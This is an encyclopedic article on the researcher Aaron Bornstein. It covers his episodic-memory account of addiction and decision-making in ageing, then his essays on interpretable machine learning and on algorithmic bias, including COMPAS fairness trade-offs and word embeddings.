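Some theorists instead extend incremental learning by assuming that each use causes a surge of dopamine, which keeps the drug's learned value high. Bornstein and Pickard objected that this explains persistent use but not relapse, and that it leaves unclear why drugs that do not act directly on dopamine are addictive. They accepted that cues can provoke craving and that craving contributes to both persistent use and relapse. But craving does not compel anyone to take a drug, and in many experimental settings most animals and people choose other rewards despite it.

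Experiments support several of the theory's premises. Bornstein's slot-machine and casino studies showed that reminders of past choices can sway healthy volunteers gambling for small sums. In animals, drug cues revive drug-seeking after it has died out. Among people who have stopped using cocaine, stress and drug cues predict craving, which is associated with later relapse. None of these findings shows that a person took a drug because they recalled an early high. *Episodic Memories and Their Relevance for Psychoactive Drug Use and Addiction*, a 2013 review, had already treated such memories as undoubtedly real but their causal role as unclear.

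A direct test of the theory would need to measure which memory a cue brings back before the person chooses. Withdrawal can be as memorable as a first high, so without that measurement researchers could explain drug use by a good memory and abstinence by a bad one after the fact. The evidence supports Bornstein and Pickard's suggested treatment even less directly. They recommended giving drug cues new or stronger links to other rewards instead of trying to break their link with the drug. A former drinker who passes a familiar bar might then recall a good evening there without alcohol.

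### Memory precision and ageing

Memory for single events declines with age, so if people use these memories to choose, some older people should choose differently. Noh, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *Memory precision and age differentially predict the use of decision-making strategies*, examined this in two experiments with 361 people aged 18 to 77, using versions of the casino task. In a separate session, 227 of them took a memory precision test like the one in the pirate study, with 128 objects to look at and 192 pictures to sort as old, similar or new. Their score was

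memory precision = P("similar" for a near copy) − P("similar" for a new object)

The subtraction corrects for people who call everything similar. Noh and colleagues then fitted a model to each person's casino choices, with separate weights for episodic sampling, incremental learning and a tendency to repeat the last choice.

People with more precise memories gave more weight to episodic sampling, with rank correlations of 0.22 in the first experiment and 0.24 in the second, on a scale from −1 to 1. In the first experiment, this correlation held after correcting for age, and precision was not detectably related to how much people relied on incremental learning. Older people relied slightly less on incremental learning (−0.09 across both experiments) and repeated their choices slightly more (0.10). The second experiment alone did not confirm either age effect, though its results were compatible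 with the first.

The second experiment also tested which memories people used. Its six rooms formed three look-alike pairs (beaches, mountains and forests), and the deck that paid best differed between the two rooms in each pair. After a reminder, people with more precise memories were influenced more by the room they had been in and less by its look-alike (correlation 0.15, p = 0.033). This fits the idea that imprecise memory leads people to sample from the wrong past events, although the evidence is modest.

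In the first experiment, which had 226 participants, both the reminded trial (p = 0.038) and its room (p = 0.021) influenced the next choice. The single-trial effect, which had disappeared in the second casino study, thus reappeared in a much larger sample. Neither age nor memory precision changed the strength of these influences, although precision did matter in the pirate study of people aged 8 to 25. Participants in both experiments also gave more weight to incremental learning than to episodic sampling. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier four-machine data, in which sampling alone had fitted every participant better.

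Noh and colleagues describe the sampled value in their model as an average over all the outcomes a person might recall, each weighted by its probability. If they took this average before calculating the chance of each choice, the sampling part would behave much like a second running average with its own learning rate. Its link with memory precision would then be weaker evidence that people recall single events. In addition, all the older participants took part online, and older people who volunteer online tend to do better on cognitive tests than their peers.

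In 2021, the National Institute on Aging awarded Bornstein $423,313 to study why older adults make errors in decisions that require planning several steps ahead, such as those about medical care and money. According to UC Irvine, he considered these decisions distinctive because they depend on episodic memory. An NIH record of what appears to be the same project, *Improving multi-step planning in aging by overcoming deficits in memory encoding*, lists a supplement of $377,711 in 2022 and an end date of January 2025. One of the project's aims was to find out whether researchers can improve people's decisions by accounting for differences in their memory.

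A larger project with Ilana Bennett, a psychologist at UC Riverside and a co-author of the 2023 ageing study, began in May 2025 and runs until April 2030. Bennett's curriculum vitae lists the grant as $3,483,938, and NIH lists $736,956 for the 2026 fiscal year under the title *Memory guided planning across the lifespan*. Bornstein and Bennett plan to measure separately how choices depend on memory for items, memory for contexts and learned regularities. Older adults will perform the tasks during fMRI. The researchers will also use diffusion imaging, which traces the connections between brain regions, to compare the striatum's contribution with that of the memory system around the hippocampus. These kinds of memory decline much further in Alzheimer's disease, but the volunteers will be cognitively normal, so applying the findings to the disease will require separate studies of patients.

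## His essays on opaque and biased algorithms

Bornstein was a postdoctoral fellow at Princeton when Nautilus published his essays *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* (2016) and *Are Algorithms Building the New Infrastructure of Racism?* (2017). Both are works of journalism in which he interviewed researchers and explained their papers. For the first, he also drew on a workshop at the 2016 International Conference on Machine Learning about interpretability, which is how far people can understand why a model gives the outputs it does.

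Bornstein does not explain in either essay why he wrote it, and the description of Shah's podcast episode *Interview with Dr Aaron Bornstein* (2020) mentions only his research on memory. Any link between the essays and his scientific work is therefore an inference. He co-authored the 2006 paper that used neural networks and decision trees to classify patients, and he contrasts the two in the first essay. He also compares the difficulty of understanding neural networks with that of interpreting brain images, which he used in his own experiments.

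### Pneumonia and asthma

The main example in the first essay comes from *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). In the mid-1990s, researchers tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. One method produced rules that people could read, including one that gave patients with asthma a lower risk than other patients. Asthma patients did die less often, but only because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment was very effective. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent them home.

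Neural networks made the most accurate predictions in the study. They had almost certainly learned the same pattern, but nobody could see it by inspecting them. Testing them on more patients from the same records would not have exposed the problem, because those patients had received the same extra care.

The researchers knew several ways to correct the networks for asthma, such as retraining them without asthma patients. They rejected the networks because they could not tell what else needed correcting. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received extra care that made them appear to be at low risk. The team instead used logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted risk factors. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but the researchers could find the weight responsible and change it.

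### Accuracy and explanation

Bornstein wrote that making a model interpretable may reduce its accuracy, because a model that must also be readable has less freedom to fit the data. He gave the example of Dmitry Malioutov, an IBM researcher who built a neural network for an insurance company and offered it a less accurate set of rules as an alternative. The company chose the rules because its staff could relate to them. Bornstein also reproduced a chart by David Gunning of DARPA, the US defence research agency, that showed deep networks (those with many layers) as the most accurate and least understandable models, and decision trees as the least accurate and most understandable.

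The argument shows that a cost is possible, but says nothing about its size. Caruana and colleagues' main result, which Bornstein left out, suggests that it can be close to zero. They returned to one of the pneumonia datasets, with 14,199 patients, and fitted a model of this form:

risk score = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + a few functions of two features each

A doctor can view each function as a graph and redraw or delete it. The researchers measured accuracy as the chance that a model would rate a randomly chosen patient who died as riskier than a randomly chosen survivor. Their model scored 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, which combine many decision trees and are hard to read. The old neural networks had scored about 0.02 higher than logistic regression on the same data, which would make them roughly as accurate as the new model.

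The new model also assigned lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably for the same reason as with asthma. The 1990s rules had not revealed the chest-pain pattern, according to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017). So the researchers had been right to suspect that the networks contained other dangerous patterns.

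Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University whom Bornstein interviewed, later disputed that the trade-off was necessary. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) pointed out that Gunning's chart had no data behind it and no units on its axes. In her own work on predicting electrical failures in New York City, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Understanding the results helped her team find errors in the data, and correcting them improved accuracy more than the choice of algorithm did.

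Her case is strongest for tables of meaningful facts, such as a patient's age and test results. Deep networks have had a large advantage with images, where a single pixel means little, but she argued that designers could make even these models partly interpretable. She and her colleagues also conceded in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) that extremely small models usually lose some accuracy.

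### Experiments on networks

Some researchers try to understand a network after training it. Jason Yosinski, a computer scientist, studied AlexNet, which sorts photographs into categories using more than 60 million adjustable numbers. Nobody can make sense of so many numbers by reading them, so he examined the network as a biologist might examine an animal. He showed it webcam images and recorded which units responded. One responded to his face, and his software indicated that darker eyes and rosier lips would strengthen the response. Bornstein compared this unit with the fusiform face area, a human brain region that responds to faces.

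Rudin told him that such after-the-fact explanations were unreliable, since a complex model could have many of them and a researcher might pick a favourite. Yosinski had a partial answer. His software could start with random static and adjust it pixel by pixel until it found the image that a unit responded to most. The resulting pictures were ghostly but recognisable examples of the category.

They were recognisable, however, partly because Yosinski had restricted the software to images with the statistical structure of natural photographs. Without this restriction, the software produced images that looked like pure static to a person but that the network labelled with maximum confidence. The name "face neuron" may therefore describe the unit's response to ordinary photographs, but it doesn't cover everything that can activate the unit.

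Dhruv Batra, then at Virginia Tech, worked with a network that answered questions about pictures by examining one small patch at a time. When his group asked whether a window had drapes, the network first examined the bottom of the picture and stopped if it found a bed. In its training pictures, windows with drapes were apparently often in bedrooms. This explanation also came after the fact, but researchers can test it by showing the network bedrooms without drapes. Rudin's objection is therefore a good reason to test such explanations before accepting them, but a weaker reason to avoid using them to find faults.

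Bornstein himself made the comparison with neuroscience, noting that researchers who study brain images also worry about reading their own ideas into them. He suggested that the difficulty might lie in studying intelligence of any kind. Two examples are too few to support such a general claim. A simpler possibility is that any system with millions of interacting parts is hard to summarise.

### Whether interpretability is worth pursuing

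Bornstein quotes Zachary Lipton, then at the University of California, San Diego, who questioned the goal of making models readable. In a 2015 blog post, Lipton argued that researchers with enormous datasets could "place faith in empirical success". Models can learn from more features than a person could keep track of, and requiring them to be readable might prevent this.

Lipton's workshop paper, *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), was more measured and distinguished several meanings of "interpretability". A model might count as interpretable if a person could work through its whole calculation in a reasonable time, if each of its parts has an intuitive meaning, or if its training method reliably reaches a known kind of solution. Others use the word for models that people can explain only after the fact. By the first standard, a very large decision tree is less interpretable than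 a small neural network, so the order on Gunning's chart depends partly on the size of the models. Lipton also argued that interpretability is desirable because some aims, such as making hiring decisions ethical, are hard to turn into a number that training can maximise.

Bornstein responded to the case for relying on results by describing an experiment from 1996. Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used software to design a circuit that could distinguish two tones. After thousands of rounds of rearranging components, the software found a design that worked almost perfectly. Some of its components had no physical connection to the others, yet the circuit needed them because they slightly altered the electrical fields around it. When Thompson copied the design to other components or changed the temperature, it failed.

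Bornstein concluded that trained systems fit their surroundings so closely that they fail elsewhere. Thompson's circuit supports the case for broader testing at least as much as the case for interpretability. Thompson could have discovered the failure without knowing its cause, but he had to take the circuit apart to explain it.

Sanjeev Arora, a computer scientist at Princeton, gave Bornstein two more reasons to pursue interpretability. First, when a task involves many decisions, as driving does, a network cannot efficiently learn which decision led to a failure, but engineers who understand the system's parts can adjust the faulty one. Second, networks transfer knowledge poorly. A network that has learned language from Wikipedia may fail on Twitter, and people who understood the network could help it adapt.

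Many of Bornstein's interviewees hoped that theorists would eventually find a few general laws of learning, like Newton's laws of motion. Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher at the City University of New York, thought that understanding might instead resemble evolutionary biology. Bornstein built on this comparison in the essay's main suggestion, that researchers might develop explanations one case at a time, as biologists classify species, with each explanation holding only in its own context. After-the-fact explanations might then be the only kind available. He did not claim that networks must remain inscrutable.

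The workshop's closing panel partly supported him, agreeing that an interpretable model must be simple but disagreeing on what "simple" meant. His suggestion does little to solve Arora's second problem, though, because explanations that hold only in familiar contexts are least useful when a network is used in a new one.

Conscious Entities, a blog on the philosophy of mind, published a response titled *a case for human thinking* in September 2016. The blogger, Peter, agreed that neural networks were hard to understand but thought the problem was an old one, and he blamed many of their failures on narrow training data. For instance, a program trained to detect crowds on a station platform might learn only to measure how dark the platform looks, and fail in summer when people wear lighter clothes. He proposed adding a module to monitor the rest of the system and report broadly what it was doing,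 which he compared to consciousness. Rudin's objection would apply here too, since someone would have to check that the module's reports were accurate.

The experimental approach that Bornstein described has since spread to language models. The hosts of Quanta Magazine's podcast *The Joy of Why* discussed a "neuroscience of AI" in 2025, and a guest in August 2026 described calls for AI researchers to borrow methods from studies of babies and animals. David Bau, an interpretability researcher, agreed in an interview with Persuasion that scientists can observe activity in a network far more easily than in a living brain. But in April 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that developers do not understand how their own systems work, as quoted in SUFE's *Can We Break Open AI's Black Box?*. Researchers also lack an agreed definition of an interpretable model,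 and *No silver bullet* (2023) argues that they are unlikely to settle on one.

### Data as infrastructure

Bornstein's second essay is about models that reproduce past discrimination. Amazon chose areas for same-day delivery using factors such as household income, and said it did not know what its customers looked like. But it combined the data by postcode, and discrimination had shaped who lived where, so the delivery map closely followed skin colour.

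Bornstein compared such data to the overpasses of Robert Moses, who planned much of modern New York's infrastructure. In Bornstein's account, Moses built them too low for buses to keep poor people, especially poor people of colour, away from Long Island's beaches. The rules on buses later changed, but the overpasses remained. Bornstein feared that biased data and software would last in the same way. He pointed out that air traffic control still relied largely on software from the 1970s and that British hospitals had been running decades-old versions of Windows.

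These examples show that software lasts, but they don't show that a biased model has to, because a company can retrain the model without replacing the system around it. The more serious risk is that the company will retrain the model on records of decisions that the old model influenced.

### COMPAS and two measures of fairness

His main example is COMPAS, a program that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 137 questions. American courts use its estimates in bail decisions. None of the questions is about race, but some are about matters that correlate with it, such as crime in the defendant's neighbourhood.

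Journalists at ProPublica compared COMPAS scores with later arrests in Broward County, Florida. Among people who were not arrested again, the program had rated Black defendants high-risk almost twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both findings were correct.

In a hypothetical example, police re-arrest 50 of the 100 people in one group and 20 of the 100 in another. In each group, a score labels 60% of the people who are re-arrested as high-risk, and police re-arrest 60% of the people with that label.

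| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and re-arrested | 30 | 12 |
| Flagged but not re-arrested | 20 | 8 |
| Not flagged but re-arrested | 20 | 8 |
| Neither flagged nor re-arrested | 30 | 72 |
| Share of flags that are right | 60% | 60% |
| Share of those not re-arrested who get a flag | 40% | 10% |

The score wrongly flags 20 of the 50 people in the first group whom police do not re-arrest, but only 8 of the 80 in the second. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general relation:

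share wrongly flagged = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − r) ÷ r × c

Here *p* is the group's re-arrest rate, *r* is the share of flags that are right and *c* is the share of re-arrested people whom the score flags. In the example, *r* and *c* are both 0.6, so the last two factors multiply to 0.4. The first factor is 1 in the first group and 0.25 in the second, so the shares wrongly flagged are 40% and 10%. If two groups have different re-arrest rates, an imperfect score that correctly flags anyone cannot have the same *r*, *c* and share wrongly flagged in both.

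In the Broward County data, the re-arrest rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If *r* and *c* had been the same for both groups, this difference alone would have made the share wrongly flagged about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual gap was larger, partly because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of re-arrested Black defendants than of re-arrested white defendants.

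Bornstein credited the proof to Jon Kleinberg, a computer scientist at Cornell, and his colleagues. By Chouldechova's more precise account, Kleinberg and colleagues' *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves a related conflict involving average scores, while her own proof concerns the two measures in the COMPAS dispute. Bornstein also described Northpointe's measure as equal overall accuracy, which is different. In the example, flags are equally reliable in both groups, but the score correctly classifies 60 people in the first group and 84 in the second.

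Equalising the errors would make the score's flags less accurate in the second group. The score could wrongly flag 40% in both groups if it flagged another 24 people in the second group whom police would not re-arrest, but then only 27% of its flags there would be right. Chouldechova told Bornstein that designers could give COMPAS equal error rates by accepting slightly lower accuracy for Black defendants, and that this "may be a tradeoff you want to make". They cannot use mathematics to decide whether they should. Kleinberg stressed that the same conflict arises when people make the judgments.

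Bornstein accused Northpointe of committing an "essentialist fallacy" by treating past arrests of people police classified as Black as a reason to expect more arrests of other Black people elsewhere. This is not quite how COMPAS works, since it does not use race as an input. His concern about the data is stronger. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, its recorded re-arrest rate will exaggerate the difference in behaviour, and a score can satisfy either measure of fairness and still reproduce that bias.

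COMPAS is also opaque, but for a different reason from the networks in the first essay: Northpointe keeps its method secret. Rudin reported that a model with three readable rules, using only age and past crimes, predicted re-arrest as well as COMPAS did. She also criticised ProPublica for inferring from a separate statistical model that COMPAS depended on race. The difference in error rates does not depend on that inference. A readable model would be easier to check, but the same conflict between fairness measures would remain.

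### Bias in language

Bornstein's last major example is word embeddings, which represent words as points in space so that words with related meanings lie close together. Programs learn them from large collections of text, along with the stereotypes in that text. Google Translate, for example, turned a gender-neutral Turkish pronoun into "he" for a doctor and "she" for a nurse.

Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed correcting this by moving the points. In Bornstein's illustration, "man" and "woman" are the bottom corners of a square, with "doctor" above "man" and "nurse" above "woman". If the sides are 1 unit long, "doctor" is 1 unit from "man" and about 1.4 units from "woman". Moving "doctor" and "nurse" to the middle of the top edge puts each job about 1.1 units from both "man" and "woman". The two jobs now share a point, but in a real embedding they can still differ in many other dimensions.

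Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, doubted that this would work for more complex ideas such as race. Bolukbasi replied that the method could handle any number of categories but acknowledged that someone had to define them in advance. For gender, his team had asked online workers to choose the categories and judge which associations were biased. Bornstein observed that this made the correction depend on what most people already considered acceptable.

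He was nevertheless hopeful about measuring prejudice, because he thought algorithms could make it visible in a form that people can analyse and perhaps correct. Narayanan and two colleagues had used distances between words to reproduce stereotypes that psychologists had found by timing people's responses. Narayanan warned him, however, that computer scientists tend to neglect harms they can't express in an equation, such as an image search for "CEO" that returns mostly white men.
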